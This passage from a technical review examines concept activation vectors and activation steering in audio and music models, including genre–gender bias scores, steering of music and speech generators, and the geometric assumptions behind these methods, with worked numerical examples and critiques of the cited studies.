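The researchers conclude that all four encoders have genre-specific gender biases. They suspect that MuQ-MuLan's are stronger because its text training reinforced cultural associations.

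### What moves a score away from 0.5

If half of a genre's test tracks have female singers, a perfect classifier gives a projection score of exactly 0.5. Any deviation comes from its mistakes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E_m - E_f}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test tracks in the genre, $E_m$ is the number of male-led tracks on the female side of the boundary, and $E_f$ is the number of female-led tracks on the male side. If the classifier classifies 90% of a genre's tracks correctly, the score must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

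By this arithmetic, MuQ-MuLan's scores can be strong only because its accuracy is lower, though Gebhardt and colleagues find the combination notable. Text training may have tied gender to genre, as they think. It may also have made the singer's voice harder to detect, leaving the classifier to rely on other cues. Whisper's Portuguese scores had to be close to 0.5 because its classifier made almost no mistakes. That accuracy already shows that Whisper represents the language of a song clearly, and the projection scores add little.

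All this depends on a balanced test set. With 80 male-led and 20 female-led metal tracks, a perfect classifier would give metal a score of 0.2 even if the encoder had no bias. The referees of *Beyond Genre* considered this the most important issue, and the meta-reviewer advised withdrawing the paper if imbalance had distorted the analysis. The published version states that the test sets are balanced, but also that tracks left over from training went to testing, which would not by itself balance the test sets.

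Even with perfect balance, instrumentation could produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical embedding, channel 1 is about 1 for a woman's voice and −1 for a man's, and channel 2 measures guitar distortion. If female-led tracks have slightly less distortion than male-led ones within most genres, and channel 1 is noisy, the classifier will use both channels. Its vector might be (1, −0.5) with a constant of zero. A metal track with a distortion of 3 and a female singer has a projection of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and one with a male singer has −2.5. Every metal track falls on the male side, so metal scores 0 even though channel 1 represents the voices correctly.

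One referee made a similar objection: female-led tracks may have different backing musicians or accompaniments in a different octave, so there is no reason to expect k.d. lang's "Hallelujah" to differ from Leonard Cohen's only in the voice. Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors may remain, but they argue that the scores reflect the encoders because the same data often produced opposite results in different encoders. This shows that the encoders differ, but instrumentation could still explain the scores, because one encoder may represent voices more clearly than another and leave its classifier less reliant on guitars. Removing the vocals from metal tracks and projecting only the accompaniment would help to settle the question. If metal accompaniments fell further to the male side than those of other genres, the singers could not be the reason.

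The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results. A t-test treats the scores from the 500 CAVs as independent measurements, but all the CAVs classify the same test tracks, and two random quarters of a dataset share about a quarter of their tracks. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the t-test would give their mean a standard error of about 0.002. But for a genre with 100 test tracks, 20 of them misclassified, chance alone would shift the score by about 0.045 if each mistake were equally likely to go either way. This error is about 20 times as large, and refitting the CAV can't reduce it. Resampling the test tracks as well, preferably by artist, would give more realistic intervals. The strongest deviations might well remain significant, but the subtle ones in Whisper and MuQ are doubtful.

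### Reranking hip-hop

Gebhardt and colleagues also tried to correct a bias. They fitted a hip-hop CAV on gender-balanced data and ranked hip-hop tracks by their projection onto it. With MuQ-MuLan, the top half of the ranking contained far more men than women, although the test set had equal numbers of both. They then mixed in the female-vocals vector:

$$v_{\text{adj}} = (1 - \lambda)\, v_{\text{hip-hop}} + \lambda\, v_{\text{female}}$$

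Suppose the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and each track is represented by its projections onto them, leaving out the constants. A male-led track at (2.0, −1.0) ranks above a female-led one at (1.6, 1.0) when $\lambda$ is 0. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the first track scores 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.42. The order flips as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds one sixth, with no change to the encoder or either embedding.

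In the experiment, the share of men in the top half fell almost linearly as $\lambda$ increased. Subtracting the male-vocals vector had a similar effect, as expected, because the two vectors are nearly opposite by construction. The researchers take the steady decline as a sign that the vectors represent vocal gender well, but any working classifier would lower the share of men by $\lambda = 1$, where the ranking uses only the female-vocals score. Listening to the tracks gave better evidence, because many of those labeled male that still ranked highly after the correction turned out to have female singers.

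All the test tracks were hip-hop, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adjusted vector still separates hip-hop from other genres. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.3$, a ballad sung by a woman at (0, 3.0) scores 0.9, while a male-led hip-hop track at (1.0, −1.0) scores 0.4. The method can add a preference as well as remove one. The example's two vectors are at right angles, so the original hip-hop score didn't depend on the female-vocals direction, but the adjusted score increases along it.

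A referee of *Beyond Genre* doubted that the procedure counts as debiasing, because it would not affect any other application built on the same embeddings. The procedure could still help a streaming service that ranks tracks this way, provided someone checks that the results are still hip-hop.

### Shifting an activation and measuring the output

Reranking changes how someone reads an embedding. A causal test changes the activation inside the network and lets the remaining layers respond. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, did this for image classifiers by adding a step of fixed length along the CAV:

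$$\Delta_k(x) = q_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x) + \alpha \hat{v}\bigr) - q_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)$$

Here $q_{l,k}$ is the part of the network from layer $l$ to the probability of class $k$, $\hat{v}$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

To compare this shift with a gradient, the researchers needed to know how much each prediction depended on a concept. They trained a network to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that contrast became a shortcut. They then adjusted the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. For pairs of images, the shift along the contrast CAV identified the more sensitive image 92% of the time. TCAV's gradient-based measure was right 45% of the time, no better than guessing, though it reached 68% to 70% at three other layers. On pictures of clothes with artificial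 textures, the difference was smaller (64% against 53%).

Pfau and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient's linear approximation, but their own test of step sizes casts some doubt on this. A step of 0.1 was small enough to approximate a derivative, changing the predictions by only 0.00002 on average, yet it still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. Part of the gap may come from measuring a change in probability, whereas for TCAV they used the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient.

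They also replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the concept labels, refits the vector, and checks how often a shuffled vector has an effect as large as the real one. As a negative control, they tested textures on great white sharks, where they expected no influence. Before any correction for multiple tests, a t-test on the shifts wrongly declared 93% of the results significant. Comparing the shifts with those along completely random directions reduced this to 40%, and the permutation test reduced it to 13%. Outperforming random directions is therefore weak evidence of an effect. A shuffled vector is a stricter control because it is fitted to the same activations as the real one.

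### Instruments inside a genre classifier

Gautam (2026) ran the clearest experiment of this kind on an audio classifier in *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*, using the genre-trained AST mentioned earlier. Classifiers for guitar, violin, piano and other instruments were most accurate in the AST's middle layers. Gautam fitted each classifier on 250 clips with the instrument and 250 without, and repeated the fit on 100 random subsamples.

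Gautam then added an instrument's vector to the activations, or subtracted it, and recorded the probability of the genre associated with that instrument, such as rock-metal for guitar. Adding the vector had more effect on clips from other genres, and subtracting it had more effect on clips from the genre itself. This would be expected if the vector supplies or removes evidence, because the rock probability has little room to rise when the network already classifies a track as rock, and a violin sonata contains little guitar to remove. The pattern appeared on both the test set and GTZAN.

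Piano served as a contrast because it is not specific to one genre. Shifting activations along the piano vector produced no strong trend in the probabilities of classical, rock-metal or jazz. If any disturbance to a layer could change the predictions systematically, this shift should have done so too.

The guitar result is less specific to the instrument if the examples share a playing style. Gautam's instrument dataset seems to be modelled on Medley-solos-DB, a collection of solo recordings in which all the guitars are distorted electric ones. A vector fitted to such clips could raise the probability of rock-metal through distortion alone. Including clean acoustic guitars in the negative set would separate the effect of distortion from that of guitar.

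Gautam also compared the guitar vector with a vector for rock-metal. Their cosine similarity was highest in the early layers, where the guitar vector had almost no effect on the prediction. The guitar vector had the strongest effect in later layers, where the two were less similar. Two concepts can therefore be closely aligned in a layer even when one has little influence on the network's decision about the other, so the projection scores in *Beyond Genre* can't replace an intervention.

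### Steering music generators

Generators produce sound, so researchers can listen for the effect of a shift. In this method, known as steering, they usually add the concept vector at every generation step to the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, steered the smallest version of MusicGen with the weights of linear genre classifiers trained on 900 ten-second clips per genre. They used CLAP to estimate the probability of the target genre rather than the original one. Steering raised this probability from 0.03 to 0.23 for classical to electronic, from 0.07 to 0.18 for rock to classical, and from 0.001 to 0.15 for jazz to rock, but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.30 for electronic to jazz. Text prompts produced smaller gains in the first three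 cases and a larger fall in the last.

In a listening test, 24 people heard pairs of steered and prompted clips and chose the more coherent blend of the two genres. They preferred the steered clip in 60% to 81% of trials, depending on the genres and on whether the listeners were trained musicians. For electronic to jazz, they chose the steered clip at least 70% of the time, although those clips had become less like jazz according to their CLAP scores. The listeners were evidently judging how well the clips blended the genres, so their preference doesn't confirm that the vector represents jazz.

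Finer musical concepts are harder to control. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, fitted small classifiers to MusicGen's activations for synthetic clips with known notes, chords and scales. They used each classifier's gradients to find the direction along which its output changes most, then added that direction to the activations during generation. Raising the steering strength from 0.15 to 0.60 increased the share of clips with the requested note from 23% to 82%, compared with 8% by chance. Asking for the note in the text prompt alone worked 44% of the time, and combining the prompt with the strongest steering worked 95% of the time.

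Steering towards a scale barely worked, raising accuracy only from 15% to 18% (guessing gives 14%). For chord progressions, accuracy rose from 7% to 11% (guessing gives 5%). Yet the researchers' classifiers identified scales and progressions in the synthetic clips with about 95% accuracy. A network can thus encode a concept well without having a direction that produces it, perhaps because a scale is a relation among many notes and the same push at every moment doesn't create one. The scores may also be low because Zhao and colleagues measured success with their own classifiers, which were trained on synthetic clips and may miss a scale in realistic music. Using these classifiers could also inflate the result for notes, so an independent pitch detector would be a better test.

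*Music Circuit* (2026) tested interventions on vocal gender with 32 new lyrics and prompts that didn't mention gender. The interventions moved the singing towards the requested gender, as judged by CLAP, while a matched random intervention did not. The evidence comes from one random seed, and because the results depended strongly on the wording of the prompts, the paper doesn't claim to have found a general gender direction.

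### Emotion and accent in speech

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. For each of four emotions, he subtracted the average activation for neutral recordings from the average for recordings of that emotion, using 800 clips per emotion from ten speakers. He then added this vector to the activations at three layers while Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences. He rated the speech with a separate emotion classifier and transcribed it with Whisper to check whether the words were still intelligible.

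| Vector added | Probability of that emotion in steered speech | In real recordings of it | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Happy | 0.48 | 0.63 | 62% |
| Sad | 0.65 | 0.45 | 51% |
| Surprised | 0.14 | 0.46 | 72% |

The angry and surprised vectors mostly made Moshi sound happy, with happiness rated at 0.33 and 0.46. Four random vectors of the same length left the speech largely neutral, with word error rates between 21% and 29%, compared with 24% without steering. The emotion vectors therefore had their own effect, though often not the intended one. When Moshi generated its own words, angry and surprised steering fell short by about as much, but sadness reached only 0.31.

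Classifiers distinguished angry, happy and surprised activations with 66% to 68% accuracy at the two deeper steering layers, where chance is 33%. Moshi therefore represents the differences between these emotions, but the vectors don't isolate them. All three emotions differ from neutral speech in similar ways, so a vector fitted against neutral speech mostly captures what they share. At the deepest steering layer, the angry vector from one half of the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the angry vector from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprised one.

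Kuli tried to fix the vectors by removing the part shared across emotions. Removing half of it raised the probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.29, above that of happiness, and lowered the probability of surprise from 0.14 to 0.04. Removing all of it almost eliminated anger as well. Relative CAVs, which use the other emotions as negatives, might work better than vectors fitted against neutral speech, though they too would omit whatever the emotions share.

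Differences between speakers can similarly contaminate an accent vector. Sun and colleagues therefore compare pairs of speakers with different accents to pairs with the same accent. The same-accent pairs indicate how much activations vary from voice to voice.

### Shifts beyond the natural range

A network's later layers are trained on the activations that real sounds produce. A large shift can create an activation that no sound would produce, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works. For example, subtracting the vibrato vector (3, 1) from a clip's activation of (1, 2) gives (−2, 1), which a ReLU layer could never output because its outputs are never negative.

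An activation can also be unnatural even if each of its values is common. In the earlier example with background hum, channel 1 was never more than one unit above channel 2. Adding five units of vibrato to a clip at (4, 4) gives (9, 4). Each value is common on its own, but no clip has both.

Some methods restore the length of the activation after the shift. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026), which removes a foreign accent from synthetic speech, uses

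$$a' = (a - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert a - \alpha v \rVert}$$

Restoring the original length prevents the activation from growing, but it also shrinks everything else in it. If $a$ has a length of 10 and the method subtracts a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the result has a length of 14.1. Rescaling it to 10 then shrinks the original content, including information about the words and the speaker, by 29%. Joe and colleagues instead divide by $1 + \alpha$, which roughly preserves the length only if the activation's original length was about 1. With a length of 50 and $\alpha = 1$, adding the genre vector would increase the length by at most 2%, while the division would halve it.

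The damage from steering often shows in measurements unrelated to the concept. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, steering towards a time signature at the highest strength raised the Fréchet distance from 0.16 to 0.49 and lowered the match with the text prompt from 0.32 to 0.26. The Fréchet distance measures how far the generated clips as a group differ from reference music. Steering towards notes raised the distance only from 0.11 to 0.18 and hardly changed the match, which makes the note result more credible.

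A step size is meaningful only relative to the size of the activations. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), which steers with the features of a sparse autoencoder, scales each step by the feature's largest observed activation. Kuli expresses the step as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer. For a CAV, the distance between the average clips with and without the concept is a natural unit, because a step of that size moves a typical clip without the concept about as far as adding the concept would. An analyst can start with a much smaller step and increase it gradually, checking both the target and other properties of the output. In Moshi, the best setting was 0.30 of the typical activation length, beyond which the speech lost intelligibility faster than the emotion improved.

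## Assumptions about the geometry of auditory concepts

An analyst who uses a CAV assumes that one direction captures the concept and that every clip either has the concept or lacks it. She may also assume that the vector means the same thing at every layer, that it represents only one concept, and that it doesn't matter where in the clip the concept occurs. Most of the evidence on when these assumptions fail comes from work on images, so applying it to sound is partly inference.

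### Concepts in several clusters

A flat boundary must separate the activations with the concept from those without it. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) points out that a single vector must also capture most of the concept's meaning, which it can fail to do even when a flat boundary exists.

Training doesn't force a network to put a concept on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a genre network's last hidden layer outputs two numbers, with opera at (1, 1), plainchant at (1, −1), blues guitar at (−1, −1) and techno at (−1, 1). The output layer can tell the four genres apart because each has its own corner. But no straight line separates the two with vibrato, opera and blues guitar, from the two without. The average activation is (0, 0) for both pairs, so the difference between the averages is zero and gives no direction.

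Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, make a similar argument with striped and plain animals, and propose representing a concept by a region instead of a direction. They assume only that nearby activations in a densely populated part of the space mostly agree on whether the concept is present. To measure closeness they use a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The concept density at a point $a$ is

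$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{-})$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept, and $\kappa$ is the kernel. In the genre example, the density is positive around opera and blues guitar and negative around the other two corners. To avoid comparing each new input with every example, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with the same kernel, which can draw a curved boundary. The concept activation region is everything on the concept side. Their class score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region.

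"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework for Concept-Based Explanations" compares regions with curved boundaries to CAVs, which use flat ones. It tests both on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the later layers. These layers have fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate 400 examples. The heartbeat data are the closest to audio, and each example is a single waveform with 187 time steps.

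Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the TCAR and TCAV scores at the second-to-last layer with the true share of each class that has the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. They conclude that TCAR describes the link between classes and concepts more faithfully. But TCAR is designed to estimate this share, so any accurate concept classifier would do well, while TCAV measures something else. Like the projection score in *Beyond Genre*, TCAR can't show that the network uses the concept.

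To check whether a concept needs a curved boundary, an analyst can fit both kinds of classifier and compare their accuracy on held-out clips. If the flat boundary does as well, the CAV is the simpler choice. Accuracy on the training clips can be misleading. In the appendix to *Concept Activation Regions*, one kernel was perfect on the training digits but worse than another on new ones. Accuracy there stopped improving at about 200 examples per set. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves used a flat boundary to test whether a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer had learned the five grades doctors use, and the boundary was 90% to 100% accurate.

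A region also provides no direction to move in. If the clusters correspond to instruments, the analyst can instead fit one vibrato CAV for singers and another for guitars. Taking larger steps along a single CAV doesn't solve the problem. Pfau and colleagues note that their method accounts for non-linearity in the layers after the CAV but not in the layers before it, a limitation they attribute to all CAV methods.

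### Pitch on a circle

Pitch class is the name of a note regardless of its octave. Suppose a layer places the twelve pitch classes evenly around a circle of radius 1, with C at (1, 0), C sharp at (0.87, 0.5), and so on to B at (0.87, −0.5). The vertical line x = 0.93 separates C from the other eleven, and the CAV for C is (1, 0).

Subtracting this vector from C once gives the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no pitch class, and subtracting it twice gives (−1, 0), which is F sharp. Subtracting it once from D, at (0.5, 0.87), gives (−0.5, 0.87), which is E. The vector therefore doesn't represent the presence or absence of C, even though the classifier is perfectly accurate. The classifier is also sensitive to noise, because C and its neighbours are 0.52 apart on the circle but only 0.13 apart along the CAV.

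The direction that leads to C depends on the starting note. Walker's method suits this case because it fits a separate vector for each ordered pair of concepts, which would mean 132 vectors for the 12 pitch classes. It finds pairs of examples directly across the boundary from each other and fits the vector most similar to the differences between them. Walker tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In almost every case, the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more than a CAV did. The boundary vectors for turning a 6 into a 0 and a 7 into a 0 also differed more from each other than the corresponding CAVs did.

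There is some evidence that music models arrange pitch in a helix, which combines a circle for pitch class with a height that increases with pitch, so that notes an octave apart lie directly above one another. In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) studied the music generators MusicGen and Jukebox. They fed in isolated notes covering three octaves, played by 92 synthesised instruments, and averaged each layer's activations over time. They kept the five directions along which the notes varied most and fitted a helix to every combination of three. They scored each fit by the inverse of the mean squared distance between the notes and the helix.

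The average score was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.37 for random points. In Jukebox, instruments ranged from 0.81 for the ocarina to 9.41 for the Hammond organ. Every instrument scored above the random points, and the researchers conclude that both models embed pitch in a helix. But scoring above random points is weak evidence. Each instrument's score was the best across all layers and all ten combinations of directions, while the score for random points apparently wasn't selected this way. Pure tones also scored above random, at 0.62, yet the researchers count them as a case without a helix. The evidence for a helix is strong for the organ but weak for the lowest-scoring instruments.

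The shape also depends on timbre. Overtones a whole number of octaves above the fundamental made the helix clearer, and most others made it less clear. For a clean electric guitar, the helix made two turns per octave, which puts C and F sharp at the same angle. The two notes then alternate along a straight line, so no flat boundary in those three dimensions can separate all the Cs from all the F sharps. Jukebox's layers have 4,800 dimensions, and the remaining ones may separate the two notes. A CAV for C fitted to organ notes may still fail on a guitar, so an analyst should test it on instruments left out of the fitting.

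A network's pitch helix may come from the sound itself. In *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch*, Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) recovered a helix without a neural network, using correlations between the frequency bands of recorded notes. They also found a circular shape in English speech, but not in urban noise.

Evidence about keys and chords is less direct. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings of the 24 major and minor chords partly follow the circle of fifths, which places C next to G and F. The model learned these embeddings from which chords occur together, not from sound. Yagi and colleagues couldn't have found the circle of fifths in Jukebox or MusicGen, because they only searched for helices with one to three turns per octave. They also cite studies in which linear classifiers recovered tempo from the middle layers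 of music models, but this doesn't show what shape the tempo representation has.

### Properties that come in degrees

Loudness, tempo and vibrato depth vary continuously, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off before fitting an ordinary CAV. With a cut-off at 120 beats per minute, clips at 119 and 121 get opposite labels, while clips at 121 and 180 get the same one.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, use the measurements directly. They worked with images of tissue, where one concept was the area of cell nuclei. Their regression concept vector is the direction in which the measurement increases fastest according to a least-squares fit:

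$$(w, b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i} \bigl(w \cdot f_l(x_i) + b - c_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the measured value for example $i$, such as its loudness in decibels. The analyst computes the sensitivity as before, but uses its size as well as its sign.

An analyst can express the size in useful units by dividing $w$ by its squared length, which gives a step that raises the predicted measurement by one unit. Suppose the fit predicts loudness in units of 10 decibels, with weights (0.3, 0.1). The squared length is 0.1, so the step is (3, 1). For a clip with the gradient (2, −1), this step raises the logit by about 5. This is only a local estimate, and the weights can also contain corrections for distractors, as in the earlier example with background hum.

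The fit assumes that equal changes in the measurement move the activation by equal amounts, so the choice of scale matters. Going from 60 to 120 beats per minute is the same change in beats per minute as going from 120 to 180, but it is larger on a logarithmic scale because it doubles the tempo, while the second change raises it by half. An analyst can fit both scales and keep the one that predicts held-out clips better. If the predictions are too high at medium tempos and too low at both extremes, or the reverse, the activations follow a curve. The analyst could then fit one vector for slow to medium tempos and another for medium to fast.

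Tempo may also be partly circular. Listeners often disagree about whether a piece has 70 or 140 beats per minute, and a network might place pieces at these two tempos close together. A single direction would then fit tempo poorly, as it does pitch class.

Regression can represent pitch class as a circle if the analyst fits two vectors, one to $\cos(2\pi p/12)$ and another to $\sin(2\pi p/12)$, where $p$ numbers the pitch classes from 0 for C to 11 for B. Together the vectors define the plane of the circle, and a rotation of 30 degrees in this plane raises the note by a semitone. The direction of a small upward step therefore depends on the clip's pitch class. At C the step points along the sine vector, and at D sharp it points against the cosine vector.

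### The same concept at different layers

Two CAVs for vibrato from different layers have the same label, but they may not have the same effect on the network. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues define two concept vectors as consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same result as adding the other at a later layer, for every input:

$$F(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2, \qquad a_2 = F(a_1)$$

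Here $F$ is the part of the network between the two layers. If $F$ contains even a single ReLU, there may be no fixed step at the later layer that matches a fixed step at the earlier one for every input. Suppose $F$ subtracts 2 from a number and replaces negative results with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 4 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of 0 leaves the output at 0.

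The researchers prove that consistent vectors can exist only if $F$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with each step along $v_1$. They consider this unlikely in a real network. In ResNet50, adding "striped" CAVs at two layers gave different results, though these were closer to each other than the results from CAVs fitted to random pictures. Some difference remained even after they optimised the later vector to match the earlier one.

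In audio, layers may also differ because their activations cover different lengths of time. One cycle of vibrato lasts about 170 milliseconds. If each activation in an early layer covers 50 milliseconds of sound and the activations are averaged over time, the resulting CAV can capture the range of pitches but not their regular rise and fall. A later layer whose activations each cover a second could represent that pattern.

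TCAV can give opposite results at different layers of the same network. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though the shape classifiers were over 93% accurate at both layers.

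To measure such disagreement, they calculate

$$C = \left|\, 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \right|$$

where $q$ is the share of layers at which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. If all eight layers agree, $C$ is 1. If six are above and two below, it is 0.5, and an even split gives 0. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet50. Complete disagreement was rare, but $C$ was 0.5 or less for 23% of the combinations on Elements and 14% in ResNet50, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

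The researchers recommend fitting CAVs at several layers. For audio, it makes sense to report each layer's result and how much time its activations cover. Agreement between layers doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound could produce the same sign at every layer.

### Combining the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by building one global concept vector from the CAVs of all the selected layers. They train their system in three stages:

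1. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder compresses the CAVs to a common length and learns to reconstruct them.
2. Another network brings the compressed CAVs for the same concept at different layers closer together and pushes them away from CAVs fitted to random pictures.
3. An attention-based network merges the results into one vector. Its training penalises differences between the TCAV scores of different layers, as well as large departures from the original CAVs.

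The autoencoders then convert the global vector back into one vector per layer, and the analyst computes TCAV scores as usual.

The researchers tested nine combinations of class and concept on each of three image networks. The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell in all 27 cases. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogleNet, it fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and for "striped" and zebras from 0.185 to 0.042. This is largely what the third stage trains the system to do, so it isn't independent evidence that the new scores are more accurate.

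Steadier scores didn't always distinguish relevant concepts from less relevant ones. In ResNet50V2, "striped" and "zigzagged" both averaged 0.597 for zebras after the correction. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scored higher than "striped" (0.628 against 0.600).

The global vector was harder to manipulate. He et al. altered the "dotted" pictures so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer resembled those of striped pictures. The ordinary TCAV score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49.

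For audio, a global vector could hide real differences between layers, such as the guitar vector's much stronger effect in the later layers of Gautam's genre classifier. Using a global vector alongside the scores for each layer seems safer than replacing those scores.

### Entangled concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if every example of the second concept scores higher on the CAV than every example without it:

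$$a_2^{+} \cdot v_1 > a_2^{-} \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for all pairs}$$

Here $v_1$ is the CAV for the first concept, and $a_2^{+}$ and $a_2^{-}$ are activations with and without the second concept. Researchers usually look for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between CAVs.

They tested this on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, they were slightly similar. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated fits of the same concept.

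Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", "red" scored highly in the version where only triangles could be red, although colour doesn't define the class. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading and argue that the network probably doesn't use red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This isn't conclusive, because any striped red shape in that version is a striped triangle, so a network that treated red as additional evidence would have made no mistakes either. Testing the network on striped red squares, which it never saw in training, would help settle whether it uses red.

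Concepts that exclude each other become entangled in the opposite way. On Elements, the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from "green" and "blue", so it also encoded the absence of those colors. In audio, this could happen with instruments if the network trained on solo recordings. A violin CAV might then partly encode the absence of a flute, which would be wrong for a recording of a violin and a flute playing together.

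The negative set can also create misleading similarities. Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that detects melanoma and fitted CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using pictures without the feature as negatives raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels then had a positive similarity of 0.11. The "regular" CAV had no positive similarity to any other concept. The researchers suspect the shared negatives caused this and don't trust the resulting TCAV scores. Kuli's vectors for angry and surprised speech, both fitted against neutral speech, had a similar problem.

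Cosine similarity can miss entanglement. A vibrato CAV of (1, 0) and a female-voice CAV of (0, 1) are at right angles, but if clips with female voices have higher values in the first channel, they will score higher on the vibrato CAV. Projecting clips with and without female voices onto the vibrato CAV tests for this. The formal definition of entanglement requires every clip with a female voice to score higher than every clip without one, so a single unusual clip can violate it. A more practical measure is the share of pairs, each with one clip of either kind, in which the clip with a female voice scores higher. A share near 0.5 means little entanglement, and a share near 0 or 1 means a lot.

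If the measure shows a problem, the analyst can balance the second concept across both sets and refit the CAV, or subtract the part of one vector that lies along the other. For example, if the violin vector is (1, 0) and the vibrato vector is (0.8, 0.6), subtracting the violin part from the vibrato vector leaves (0, 0.6). This is easy but may also remove something that belongs to vibrato, much as removing the shared part of the emotion vectors in Moshi also removed something that belonged to anger.

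### Position in pitch and time

When an analyst flattens a convolutional layer, as Kim and colleagues do, the CAV has separate entries for each position. By Nicolson and colleagues' definition, a CAV depends on position if examples with the concept in one place always score higher than examples with it in another. To see where a CAV has its weight, they compute its length at each position:

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{c} v_{ijc}^2}$$

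In audio, $i$ is the frequency position, $j$ is the time position and $c$ is the channel. If most clips in a vibrato set start with the vibrato, $S_{ij}$ may be largest near the beginning of the time axis.

When the concept could appear anywhere in the pictures, the average map over 30 CAVs was nearly uniform. Individual CAVs still had uneven maps, but the unevenness cancelled out in the average. When the concept was always on one side, the map was strongest on that side.

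The difference can also show up in the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored highly, while those for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from random CAVs. The class was defined by location, so the method found a known dependence. A vision transformer showed much smaller differences between left and right. A spectrogram transformer might therefore depend less on position than a convolutional network, but this hasn't been tested on audio.

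Moving a sound sideways in a spectrogram changes when it happens, and moving it up or down changes its pitch. An analyst usually wants a vibrato CAV to be insensitive to both changes. But a walking bass is by definition low, so its CAV should depend on register.

Shifting a spectrogram vertically is the same as transposing the sound only if the frequency axis is logarithmic. Transposing a note with energy at 200, 400 and 600 Hz up an octave moves the energy to 400, 800 and 1,200 Hz. Shifting the note up by 200 Hz on a linear axis instead gives 400, 600 and 800 Hz, which are still overtones of 200 Hz. A mel axis is nearly linear at low frequencies and nearly logarithmic at high ones, so transposing the audio and recomputing the spectrogram is safer than shifting the spectrogram directly.

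To check whether a CAV depends on position in time or pitch, the analyst can fit separate CAVs for early and late vibrato, or for low and high vibrato, and compare their TCAV scores. If she wants a vector that doesn't depend on position, she can add randomly delayed and transposed copies of the clips to both sets. In the melanoma study, randomly flipping the pictures made the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate.

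### What averaging over time removes

Pooling over time makes a CAV independent of when a sound occurs, but it can also remove the order of events. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each frame, and a rising and a falling figure produce the same four activations in opposite orders:

| Figure | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 2) | (2.5, 1) |
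| Falling | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1) |

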